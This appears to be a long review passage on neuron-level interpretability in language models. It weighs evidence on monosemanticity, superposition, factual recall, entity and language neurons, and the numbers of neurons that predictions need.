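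Random text is an easy comparison because most random passages have nothing to do with Colorado. A judge could do almost as well with the description "places in the American West". Passages about Utah or Denver, Pennsylvania, would be a much better test of whether the neuron responds to Colorado specifically. A description can also score highly while missing a second job. If tornadoes account for 2 per cent of a neuron's strong firings, a judge given a description that mentions only Colorado can still predict the other 98 per cent.

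Accuracy of 95 per cent is also less useful than it sounds for finding a neuron's rare firings in ordinary text. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds of passage. In 100,000 passages, the judge correctly flags 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires strongly and wrongly flags 4,995 of the others, so the neuron fires strongly in fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged passages.

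*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) proposes a harder test. Its authors designed it for the units of sparse autoencoders, but it works for neurons too. A judge uses a description to put new passages in order of low, medium and high activation. The description's score is its "lift":

lift = average score with the description − average score of an uninformative guess

Someone who orders one passage of each kind at random gets the full order right one time in six. To do much better, they need a description that distinguishes a weak response from a strong one. "Places in the American West" would no longer be good enough if the neuron responds weakly to Utah and strongly to Colorado.

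Tigges and colleagues' simulation test is more demanding than detection, and it measures effects. They ablate a neuron, which makes the model's predictions worse, then put back activations that a judge has predicted, token by token, from the description alone. For strong activations, this undid 73 per cent of the damage that could be undone. Because the test measures damage to the model's predictions, errors count for more where the model relies on the neuron. The remaining 27 per cent shows that some of what the model uses in the neuron's strong activations is either missing from the description or something the judge could not work out from it.

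All of these results are best for strong activations. Kopf and colleagues found the same pattern in the older models. Their descriptions fitted the top quarter of a neuron's activations about as well as in their main test, but fitted the lower quarters less well. Leaving out weak activations is reasonable if the model hardly uses them. Tigges and colleagues provide some support for this, as deleting the weakest 92 per cent did little damage to the model's predictions on average. But superposition would be hard to see in strong activations alone. If a model represents a feature by slightly raising the activation of 500 neurons, the feature may never activate any one of them strongly. An audit of strong activations could then find that each of the 500 neurons has one job and miss the feature entirely.

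### What a neuron adds to the stream

Shone and Dunlap (2026) call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Researchers use steering vectors to push a model's residual stream in a chosen direction, for example towards politeness. A neuron does something similar whenever the context activates it.

A neuron with a fixed output vector can still add more than one concept. If we treated neuron 1's contributions in the nine-neuron network as an output vector, the neuron would push towards all four of its features whenever it was on. We would expect the same in a real model if unrelated features shared neurons in this way.

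Shone and Dunlap looked for this in open-weight models with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of slopes that gives the change in each output for a small change in each input. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains that the lens interprets an activation by its average first-order effect on the model's present and future outputs. For example, if a small step along a neuron's output vector raises the score of "John" by 0.2 in one text and 0.4 in another, the average effect is 0.3. The words with the highest averages show what the neuron tends to make the model output.

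They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. If most neurons were like neuron 1 in the toy network, the share should have been far higher. A neuron that promotes one concept at its positive pole and another at its negative pole doesn't count towards this share, because it never adds both at once.

The lens's limits could make neurons look tidier than they are. Its average can hide effects that depend on context. If the same step raises a word's score by 0.6 in half of all texts and lowers it by 0.6 in the other half, the average is zero and the lens shows no effect. According to Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, some positions in the average also have very noisy slopes, which corrupt it. They got better readings by sorting activations into clusters and mostly discarding the clusters that gave poor readings.

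More seriously, the lens can show only what the model is disposed to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the representations it can show rest on much more automatic processing. A neuron might promote one word and also do something that has no word, such as tracking whether a bracket is open. The lens would probably show only one of these two jobs. Besides using the lens, Shone and Dunlap tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off and moving outputs between layers.

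Their second finding, from moving outputs between layers, was that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This matters because every later layer can use what a neuron has added. If the same output vector meant "John" at layer 6 and "boat" at layer 20, the neuron would have one output but several effects. Earlier researchers had reason to worry about this, because representations appeared to change from layer to layer.

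Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, gives theoretical reasons why neurons might have less superposition than the residual stream they write to. Superposition causes interference, and using it everywhere would cause too much interference. The residual stream also needs compression much more than the neurons do. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in total, and they all write to a stream with only 4,096 entries. Linsefors adds that a method for splitting a model's weights into separate working parts found fewer parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If that count is complete, these layers have enough neurons that they don't need superposition.

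### The John neuron

Shone and Dunlap found that neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when a prompt asks about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and when a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. Judged by its output, the neuron does the same thing in both cases, even though it responds to two unrelated topics, computer security and the New Testament.

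An automated description of when this neuron activates, the kind used in much past work, doesn't mention John. The sign of the activation is also easy to get wrong. When the gate is open, this neuron's activation is always negative, so the reverse of its output vector promotes "John". Someone who looked up the words that the output vector itself promotes would learn what the neuron would do if its activation were positive.

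Whether the neuron is too coarse depends on what is being explained. The table adds two prompts to Shone and Dunlap's pair, on the assumption that the neuron stays off for both new ones.

| The prompt asks for | Answer | About religion? | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| The password cracker called "… the Ripper" | John | No | On |
| The author of the fourth Gospel | John | Yes | On |
| The author of the second Gospel | Mark | Yes | Off |
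| The Victorian murderer called "… the Ripper" | Jack | No | Off |

Suppose the four prompts are equally common. Determining whether the model outputs "John" or another name takes one bit of information, and the neuron's state provides all of it. Determining whether the prompt is about religion also takes one bit, but the neuron's state provides none of it, because one of the two possible prompts is religious whether the neuron is on or off. Determining which of the three names the model outputs takes 1.5 bits, and the neuron's state provides one bit of that.

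For the first question, the neuron is much like redness in the pigeon example, since the model would have said "John" whether the topic was the program or the evangelist. An explanation that cites the neuron captures what the two cases have in common, and it is better for not distinguishing between them. It is useless for the second question for the same reason.

One could object that this makes proportionality too easy to satisfy. Layer 28 is near the end of a 32-layer model, and "it said John because a neuron that promotes John was on" is close to citing the variable D, which was defined by the output it was supposed to explain. But we can measure and set the neuron without looking at the output, and the neuron could be on while the model says something else, so the explanation could be false, unlike one that cites D. It still covers only the last step. To learn how the model got from "fourth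 Gospel" to "John", we would have to find out what switched the neuron on, and the answer will involve earlier neurons that do distinguish the Gospel from the password cracker.

The example also doesn't show that the model needs this neuron to output "John". Other neurons may add "John" too, and Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. So even if the first fault in the argument doesn't apply to this neuron, the second still could.

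### Passing one test and failing another

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* gives five related criteria for whether a unit has a single meaning, and a unit can pass some and fail others. The table applies them to the John neuron and to Cammarata's "do it yourself" neuron.

| Criterion | John neuron | "Do it yourself" neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on a coherent set of inputs | No, if we sort by topic; yes, if we sort by the next word | Partly, since each trigger resembles another |
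| Reliably detects one concept | Not the Gospel or the program; perhaps "John comes next" | No, if "iy" alone still excites it |
| Has a short description | Yes: "adds John" | Only if we include its history |
| Has one causal role | Yes, for the two known prompts | Depends on what later layers do with it |
| Cannot be split into smaller parts | No, we could separate the two topics | No, we could separate the three triggers |

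*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* holds that some of these criteria are only inconclusive evidence of a single meaning, and that others describe what makes a unit easy for people to understand. The deciding criterion here is about grain, and it requires that splitting the unit not improve the explanation. Separating the neuron's firings into Gospel firings and password firings adds nothing to an explanation of why the model said "John", but it supplies what was missing from an explanation of how the model identified the topic. The neuron therefore has one meaning for the first explanation and two for the second.

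This also affects how we should combine the three studies. Cammarata counts jobs and allows related offshoots, Tigges and colleagues count groups of circuits, and Shone and Dunlap count concepts in the output. All three studies found less mixing than earlier researchers did, and it is encouraging that different methods agree. But the 90 per cent and 99 per cent figures measure different quantities, and the first two studies are not fully independent, since Cammarata is an author of both.

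### Would other texts give other results?

The apparent meaning of a neuron can depend on the texts researchers use, which is a weakness of both the earlier evidence against neurons and the new evidence. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises this objection to both Goodfire studies. We interpret models partly to predict what they will do in situations nobody has tried, and an explanation that works on familiar text may fail in those situations. The post suggests testing neurons on nonsense, strange tokens known to disrupt models, jailbreaks, system prompts that tell a model how to behave, and invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes that an explanation should tell us more about the model's behaviour than we would learn from reading the prompt alone.

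*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes the general form of the problem, in which researchers show that a model is sensitive to a component on particular inputs and then claim that the component has the same causal role everywhere. For the John neuron, two prompts are enough to show that unrelated topics can lead to one effect, but not that the neuron never does anything else.

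A rare second job is easy to miss. If 1 per cent of a neuron's strong firings belong to a second job, a researcher who reads 100 strong firings at random has a 37 per cent chance of seeing none from that job (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Reading only the 100 strongest could be worse if the second job also produces weaker firings. And if the corpus contains no jailbreaks, reading firings from it won't show what the neuron does during one.

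Better controls would help. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) treats the interpretation of a neuron as the result of both the inputs shown to the model and the rule that turns activations into a verdict. To find neurons for the "for" loop in computer code, the paper also tests the word "for" where it does not start a loop, and measures how each neuron responds to ordinary code. Without the first control, a neuron that responds to the word could be mistaken for one that responds to the loop. The equivalent control for the John neuron would be texts that repeat the name "John" but in which the next word is something else.

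Some of a neuron's apparent selectivity may also come from how the model routes tokens. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts, while the others stay idle. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that expert neurons look unusually selective, in that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the same tokens without the router. For example, a neuron that responds to nouns in general will look like a detector of French nouns if its expert receives only French.

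Such a neuron does act only on French nouns when the model runs normally, so the description isn't false. But the router is partly responsible for that selectivity, much as the rest of a circuit is partly responsible for what a mode does. inneratom-ai did not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, so the effect may be smaller there. Routing can't explain Cammarata's 90 per cent in Qwen3-32B, which has no router. The group plans to test that figure separately by labelling neurons itself.

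## How many neurons does one fact or prediction need?

The John neuron looks much less mixed when we judge it by its output, but the model may be able to predict "John" without it. The other half of the argument is that a single neuron is too fine a grain because each feature is spread over many neurons. "Spread" can mean at least three things, and one of them does not support the argument.

### Parts, copies and contributions

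Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" if three neurons together add at least 4 points to the score for "Paris". The points could be divided among the neurons in three ways.

- **Joint encoding.** The three neurons represent the Eiffel Tower together and add 2 points each. Each also helps represent other, unrelated features, like the neurons in the nine-neuron network.
- **Copying.** Each neuron detects the Eiffel Tower and nothing else, and each adds 2 points.
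- **Adding up.** One neuron detects the Eiffel Tower and adds 3 points. Another responds to anything French and adds 2, and another responds to European tourist sights and adds 2.

In all three cases, the model still answers "Paris" after losing any one neuron, but not after losing two, so counting how many neurons we have to remove can't tell the cases apart. We can learn more from how the neurons respond to other texts. If the text is about Camembert, the French neuron should fire if the neurons add up, and none of the three should fire if they are copies. With joint encoding, one of them might fire because it also happens to help represent cheese.

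The argument's premise is that a typical feature involves several neurons, which is true under joint encoding and copying. Under adding up, each feature has its own neuron, and the answer has several causes. An explanation that cites only the French neuron is still incomplete, but replacing neurons with features would not help, because a complete explanation would have to cite three features.

### Counting neurons per token

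For each token, the router in each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B chooses experts that together contain 4,096 neurons. Tigges and colleagues kept the most strongly activated of these neurons and set the rest to zero. They did not change the shared expert, a group of neurons that runs on every token. When they kept only 320 neurons per layer, or 7.8 per cent of the 4,096, the model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent.

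The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. If the loss was 2.00 before the ablation, deleting more than nine-tenths of the activations would raise it only to 2.058 and lower the typical probability of the right token from 13.5 to 12.8 per cent.

This result also counts against the idea that the model represents most of its features by slightly raising the activations of hundreds of neurons at once. If it did, deleting the weakest activations should have done far more damage. But the 320 neurons with the strongest activations could still encode features individually or jointly. The count would be the same whether they represented 320 features with one neuron each or 32 features with ten neurons each.

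An average can also hide damage to rare behaviours. If the whole increase fell on one token in a hundred, the loss on those tokens would rise by 5.8, and the right token's probability would fall to about 1/330 of its former value. Most tokens in ordinary text don't require the model to recall an obscure fact, so it could lose many such facts with little effect on the average. This is one reason testingthewaters wanted to know which documents and prompts the Goodfire results came from.

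inneratom-ai reversed the test. They fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons a model has to keep on each token to stay within it. They did this for 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Of these, 17 were dense, which means that every neuron runs on every token, and six were mixture-of-experts models.

In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has about 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed across all layers rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

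| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Larger models therefore look cleaner by the share of neurons needed but harder to understand by the number, which matters more to someone who has to read the explanation.

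It isn't clear why the number rises. Larger language models may use more considerations in each prediction, or more neurons for each consideration. The test is also somewhat stricter for them, because they start with a lower loss and 2.9 per cent of it is a smaller amount. More specialised neurons need not raise the count. Cammarata found that a general car neuron splits into neurons for many kinds of car in larger image networks, but only the neuron for the right kind has to fire.

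inneratom-ai also recalculated the figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with the shared expert included. Tigges and colleagues kept all of that expert's neurons, so their rule actually keeps about 18 per cent of the neurons that run on a token. When inneratom-ai ranked all these neurons together, the model needed 12 per cent of them to stay within the same limit. That is still a small share, but it is half as large again as the original 7.8 per cent.

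Even the corrected share is hard to compare with the share for a dense model, because the router excludes most neurons before any are counted. *The Expert Strikes Back* used sparse probes to compare the two kinds of model and found that neurons in experts are consistently less polysemantic, especially when the router chooses fewer experts. Training may make these neurons more specialised, or the router's sorting of tokens may make them look selective, as inneratom-ai's clustering test on two models suggests.

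### What a count per token leaves open

The 286,000 neurons are those that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for everything it does at a token. When a model completes "The capital of France is", it has to continue in English, put a noun after "is", capitalise a name and choose a city. It also prepares information for later tokens. If we ask why it wrote "Paris" rather than "Berlin", we can leave out most of this, because both answers are capitalised English names of cities. The explanation may therefore involve only a small fraction of the neurons that the model needs to predict the token well.

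Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model used a singular or a plural verb. A count per token is therefore a poor estimate of how many neurons one behaviour needs. It isn't a safe upper limit either, because the test tolerates some damage and could delete the neurons behind a rare fact.

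We have to intervene on a behaviour to find out whether single neurons are too fine a grain for explaining it. Researchers have done this most often with factual recall.

### From knowledge neurons to entity cells

*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) traces this research to Geva and colleagues, who observed in 2021 that MLP blocks often store knowledge as keys and values. A neuron's input weights are the key, and its output vector is the value. If each key stood for a subject and each value for an attribute, a fact could have its own neuron.

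In 2022, Dai and colleagues looked for "knowledge neurons" that mattered across different wordings of the same fact. Others developed ways to edit facts by changing the weights of MLP blocks. Chen, Dejl and Toni point out in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* that most of the earlier work dealt with facts about named entities, often with one-token answers, in smaller models. Later attempts to explain recall neuron by neuron were less encouraging. Shone and Dunlap cite studies by Nanda and colleagues (2023) and Chughtai and colleagues (2024) as reasons the field came to see factual recall as distributed.

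Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons that represent the subject of a fact, whatever the fact is. They gave models prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and ranked every neuron by how strongly and consistently it responded to the name:

score = (mean activation)² / standard deviation of the activation

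The researchers first rescaled each activation by how the neuron behaves on general prompts. They then scored each neuron by dividing its squared mean by its standard deviation, so a neuron with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 36, while one with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5 scores only 20. They called the highest-scoring neuron for each of 200 well-known entities a candidate "entity cell". In Qwen2.5-7B, 99 per cent of the candidates were in the first six of 28 layers. The researchers usually found the same cell for Obama when they misspelled the name, and for Paris when they wrote the name in other languages.

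They then multiplied each cell's activation by a negative number. Setting the Obama cell to −3 times its normal activation lowered the model's score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, but barely changed its score for Trump (0.996). By a similar test, 131 of the 200 cells were specific to their entity.

This is weaker evidence of necessity than it looks, because reversing a neuron does more than remove it. The three copies each add 2 points to "Paris", which needs 4. If we set one copy to zero, the other two still supply 4 points and the model still answers "Paris". If we instead multiply that copy by −3, it contributes −6 and the total falls to −2. Reversing one neuron can therefore erase a fact that the model would still recall if the neuron were removed.

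Yona and colleagues also tested whether activating one neuron was enough for the model to answer questions about an entity. They replaced the entity's name in each question with "X", set the model's internal state at X to an average over many entities, and then activated the entity's neuron. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, the right answer was among its five most likely next tokens 1.8 per cent of the time without this activation and 63.3 per cent with it. Activating another entity's neuron instead gave 1.8 per cent. One neuron was enough for 41 of the 79 entities tested, and using up to five neurons added only one more entity.

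Yona and colleagues chose the activation strength separately for each entity, from a range that went up to 200 times the usual difference from the average. They accept that this may make the results too favourable. At such strengths, one neuron might also produce an effect that normally takes several. The effects were weaker and less consistent in the other six models they tested.

Still, the experiment with X is good evidence that one neuron can specify which entity a question is about in Qwen2.5-7B, though that doesn't make the neuron enough for the whole fact. Yona and colleagues describe these neurons as access points to distributed factual circuits. The Obama neuron is equally active for questions about Obama's wife and his birthplace, so it can't explain why the model names one rather than the other.

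### Many neurons with related concepts

Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so most single neurons fail the necessity test as causes of the model's recall of a fact. But Shone and Dunlap also found that the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, and that the model recalls facts along several interpretable paths.

We would expect this if facts depended on the summed contributions of neurons. If the spread came mainly from joint encoding, the neurons behind a fact should resemble neuron 1 in the nine-neuron network and represent several unrelated things, including the fact. A researcher who listed those neurons would find few that seemed related to the fact.

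We should be cautious because researchers find these neurons by their effect on the answer. A neuron that makes "Paris" more likely will probably seem related to Paris when we read its output vector, whatever else it does. But if such neurons also carried parts of unrelated features, their output vectors should often promote unrelated concepts too, and Shone and Dunlap rarely saw this. Relatedness doesn't rule out copying, though, because ten neurons that all promoted "Paris" in the same contexts would all seem related to the fact.

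We could tell whether neurons are copies of one another or add up different information by comparing when they fire across many texts. Copies should almost always fire together, whereas a neuron for French things should often fire without a neuron for towers. We could also test which contrasts each neuron helps explain. Copies would all help with the same contrasts, but a neuron for French things may explain why the model chose Paris rather than Rome without explaining why it chose Paris rather than Lyon.

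Neurons that promote the right answer don't necessarily store the fact either. *Darkness Visible* (2026) studied a late MLP block (layer 11) of a language model on 160 factual prompts. The researchers added back the contributions of its neurons one at a time, starting with the largest, to see whether together they would produce the answer. Even when the context left few possible completions, the neurons produced the right one only 11 per cent of the time. The researchers concluded that the block mainly amplifies a prediction the model has already made.

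A count of the neurons that affect an answer can therefore include some that identify the subject, some that supply the attribute and some that amplify the result. An explanation of where the fact comes from could leave out the amplifiers. But the evidence on amplification comes from one late block, and *Darkness Visible* acknowledges earlier work in which MLP blocks in the middle layers promoted the correct attributes.

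### Linsefors's four reasons

Whether joint encoding is common depends partly on whether MLP neurons use superposition at all. Linsefors expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, and limits this claim to well-trained models near full capacity, because a model with spare capacity does not need compression anywhere.

Linsefors's first reason is interference. Suppose a stream has 4,096 entries and 100 unrelated features are active, whose directions overlap at random. The typical overlap between two directions is 1/√4,096, or 1/64, so a neuron that detects one other feature picks up noise of about √100/64, or 0.16 of that feature's full signal. A threshold of 0.5 removes nearly all of this noise. If the neuron detects ten features at once, the noise grows to about 0.49 and regularly crosses the threshold. A neuron devoted to one feature therefore passes less noise to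 later layers than a shared neuron does.

Another reason is the residual stream's greater need for compression. Linsefors also thinks that networks could correct the errors that superposition causes, but that doing so would probably not be worthwhile.

The remaining reason is that the count of working parts in the MLP layers was lower than the number of neurons. This is the most direct evidence of the four, but it doesn't show that each part has its own neuron. If there are fewer parts than neurons, some parts may well use several.

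Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), researchers at Anthropic, defend the opposing view in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They hold that each neuron's activation contributes to several features, which vary with the context. They also think that features interfere when the model passes them through the low-dimensional residual stream. Linsefors would reject the first claim but accept something like the second.

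### Computing with too few neurons

Theorists have shown that a network can compute with features in superposition as well as store them. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, consider a network that receives m features, each on or off, and has to report for every pair of features whether both are on. The obvious solution uses one neuron for each pair:

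ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The AND of two features is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 features, a network that used one neuron for each pair would need 499,500 neurons.

Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and let it fire when at least two of them are on. A later layer detects whether French and legal language are both present by averaging the activations of all the neurons connected to both. Suppose there are 20 such neurons, two of which are also connected to dates. In a French legal text without dates, each of the 20 has an activation of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the average is 1. In a non-legal French text with dates, only those two neurons fire, so the average is 0.1, a small error because the correct value is 0.

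This is a clear case of joint encoding. Removing one of the 20 neurons lowers the correct reading only from 1 to 0.95, so a single neuron is too fine a grain. If each neuron is connected to 30 features, it helps detect 435 pairs of them, so it is also too coarse. If trained language models work like this, both halves of the argument are right.

Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough network with random weights will almost certainly contain this information about pairs in readable form. They take this as a reason to think that real networks may use something like their construction. But reading the pairs out requires the right weights, and the proof doesn't show that training would give later layers those weights. The information may be readable but go unused, as with the letters in Millière and Buckner's pond.

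Their savings are also asymptotic, which means that they are certain only for large enough networks. In the simplest version of the construction, the number of neurons grows as

(log m)⁸ / ε²

where ε is the permitted error. If we take the unknown constant to be 1 and use natural logarithms, then for 1,000 features the top of this fraction alone is about 5 million, ten times the number of neurons in the obvious solution. A better proof might give a much smaller number, so this doesn't show that superposition is inefficient for networks of ordinary size. It does mean that the theorem can't tell us how much a particular language model would save.

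Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, found limits to such savings. For a broad class of tasks, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. A layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with 14,336 neurons, could compute up to roughly 15 million features, give or take a constant factor. That is far fewer than the exponential number of features that n neurons could represent, but it is still about a thousand per neuron, so lack of capacity does not prevent superposition in MLP neurons.

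Interference may be one. Adler and Shavit's own construction makes no errors, but it assumes that only a few features are active at once. If as many as v are active, it can need more neurons by a factor that grows as

v × 2ᵛ × log m

With two active features, the product of the first two terms is 8. With twenty, it is about 21 million, which would wipe out the saving. A trained network can tolerate some errors, so it may not need such a strict guarantee. Adler and colleagues later found that toy networks trained in the usual way learn one of the techniques in the construction, but nobody has shown that language models do.

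The disagreement is clearest over error correction. Hänni and colleagues showed how to add layers that remove accumulated errors, so that a deep network can keep computing in superposition. Linsefors doesn't dispute that such layers could exist, but doubts that they would be worth the resources they use. The theorems can't settle this, because the answer depends on how many features are useful for predicting text and how often they occur together.

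### More facts than neurons

One objection to Linsefors is that language models seem to know far more facts than they have neurons. *MLPs are Hebbians* reports that, in several studies, the number of facts trained models store grows with their size as fast as theory allows. Using one neuron per fact would be very wasteful by that standard. A gated neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has three lists of 4,096 weights, or 12,288 in total. Specifying one of 1,024 answers takes 10 bits, so even if each weight stored only one bit, a neuron's weights could hold more than 1,200 such answers.

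A neuron can help store many facts without superposition, because facts can share features. A layer with 100 neurons, each devoted to one feature, has 161,700 combinations of three active neurons. The neurons for "French", "tower" and "tourist sight" might together make "Paris" a more likely prediction, and each also belongs to thousands of other combinations. The model could therefore store more facts than it has neurons while each neuron keeps a single meaning.

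This scheme would not fit every set of facts, because a neuron adds the same vector, apart from size and sign, in every combination it belongs to. Facts that follow patterns should be easier to store this way than arbitrary ones like telephone numbers. For arbitrary facts, a model may have to use something closer to a lookup table, in which the cases where a neuron fires have nothing in common.

For arbitrary facts, the most useful unit may also be larger than a neuron. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) describes small transformers with an MLP block that stores which author wrote which book. Replacing this block with one that stored different authors for the books raised the loss on the other words by only about 3 per cent. The whole block was therefore a clean unit for changing a set of facts, whether or not the facts inside it shared neurons.

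### If Linsefors is right

Without superposition in the MLP neurons, the argument about grain would lose its main theoretical reason to expect neurons to encode information jointly. But features could still be misaligned with individual neurons, and a model could still use several copies of a neuron. Experiments would have to establish how often either happens.

Even if every neuron had a single meaning, the crowded residual stream would still make it hard to connect neurons in different layers. Two neurons can have a strong connection in the weights because their directions happen to overlap, even if they never fire together. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights when they are useless or harmful to the model's behaviour. An explanation that traced a fact from one neuron to the next would have to leave them out.

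The premise that a typical *feature* involves several neurons would then need better evidence than it has now. We could still keep the weaker premise that a typical *answer* depends on several neurons, which Shone and Dunlap's results directly support for facts. This weaker premise implies that most single-neuron explanations of a fact are incomplete. But it gives us no reason to prefer learned features, since an explanation that cited only one of the contributing features would be incomplete too.

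## Which behaviours do one neuron or a few explain?

Models usually need many neurons to recall a fact, but some other behaviours depend on one neuron or a small group. Studies published between 2017 and 2024 reported the best-known single neurons, but later experiments have weakened the case for some of them. In 2026, researchers found small groups of neurons that pass stricter tests.

### Sentiment and the word "an"

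Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network to predict 82 million Amazon product reviews one character at a time. They found that one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. A classifier using only this unit labelled 92.30 per cent of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for one using all 4,096. The network wrote positive reviews when they fixed the unit at 1 and negative ones when they fixed it at −1, although some of the negative reviews contained positive sentences. The network was recurrent, an older design than the transformer, so its "sentiment neuron" is not an MLP neuron.

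There is good evidence that the unit is sufficient to make the network write a favourable review rather than an unfavourable one, but weaker evidence that it is necessary. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) deleted the unit from the classifier's inputs and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy on film reviews fell only from 92.28 to 91.77 per cent. On a set of shorter reviews, 100 units chosen at random usually did better than the sentiment unit alone. Other units therefore carried much of the same information. But they removed the unit only from the classifier, not from the running network, so we don't know whether the network could still write favourable reviews without it.

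In later language models, the compact unit that explains a behaviour seems to be a direction in activation space. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* reports that a single direction mostly captures sentiment in a range of models, and that intervening on it changes their behaviour. Such a direction need not align with any one neuron.

*We found an neuron in GPT-2* addresses a narrower question: why GPT-2 Large writes "an" rather than "a". One prompt ended with "I climbed up the apple tree and picked", and another had "lemon" instead of "apple". Patching one layer-31 neuron's activation from the apple prompt into the lemon prompt restored 50 per cent of the difference between the scores for "an" and "a". Patching the whole MLP layer restored 49 per cent, so the other neurons in the layer contributed nothing on balance.

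The neuron is therefore partly sufficient. It may not be necessary, because the output vectors of several other neurons also promote "an". It does well on the test of serving only one feature, because in a sample of about 10 million tokens, the model predicted "an" more often as the neuron's activation rose, and always predicted it at the highest activations. By contrast, a neuron in layer 28 promotes both "though" and "however". That neuron could help explain why the model wrote a word of contrast rather than a noun, but it is too coarse to explain why the model wrote "though" rather than "however".

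A more recent example is a first-layer neuron in GPT-2 Small that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) found it by using the model's weights to estimate how the surrounding text would affect each neuron. This shows what the neuron responds to. To explain why the model wrote "colour" rather than "color", we would also need to change the neuron's activation and see what happens to the spelling.

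### Neurons for particular languages

Several studies have looked for neurons that a model uses for only one language. The behaviour to be explained is how well the model processes a given language, such as Vietnamese. A widely used method called LAPE selects neurons that are active much more often in one language than in others. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) tested whether Llama 2 7B depends on the neurons that LAPE selects. Setting the Vietnamese neurons to zero slightly raised the model's accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test, from 37.2 to 38.3 per cent.

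Le and Li instead selected neurons by their estimated contribution to the model's output. Ablating their Vietnamese neurons lowered the Vietnamese score to 22.3 per cent, no better than guessing among four answers, so these neurons pass the necessity test. But they are not specific to Vietnamese, because ablating them also lowered accuracy on an English test from 45.8 to 35.2 per cent. The method failed for Chinese, where ablating random neurons did more damage than ablating the selected ones.

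Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, got much cleaner results in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They measured each neuron's average activation, ignoring its sign, on English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. For each domain, they ablated the 2 per cent of neurons whose activity was most concentrated in it. In Mistral 7B, ablating the Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 8.58 more than ablating random neurons did, which divides the typical probability of the right token by about 5,300. The loss on English rose by only 0.013.

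Activation worked as a guide here, although it had failed for Le and Li. The models and tests differ, but one likely reason is that LAPE counts a neuron as active only when its activation is positive, and so ignores negative activations. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares neurons over their full range of activations, including negative ones. In two models, this produced up to 4.9 times as much damage to the target language per neuron.

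There is also some evidence of sufficiency, as Armstrong and colleagues cite studies in which researchers changed a model's output language by manipulating language neurons. Researchers can do this by adding to the neurons' activations or multiplying them, as in *Language Arithmetics* (2025). But 2 per cent of a model's neurons is about 4,600 to 9,200 neurons in the three models, so these results support explanations in terms of large groups rather than single neurons. The groups may also have broader functions than their names suggest, since ablating the code neurons lowered accuracy on mathematical word problems written in English by 16 to 24 percentage points more than ablating random neurons did.

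### Neurons that regulate confidence

Some neurons in a model's last layer affect how confident it is in its prediction but have little effect on which token it predicts. Researchers call them entropy neurons, because entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible tokens. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how they work.

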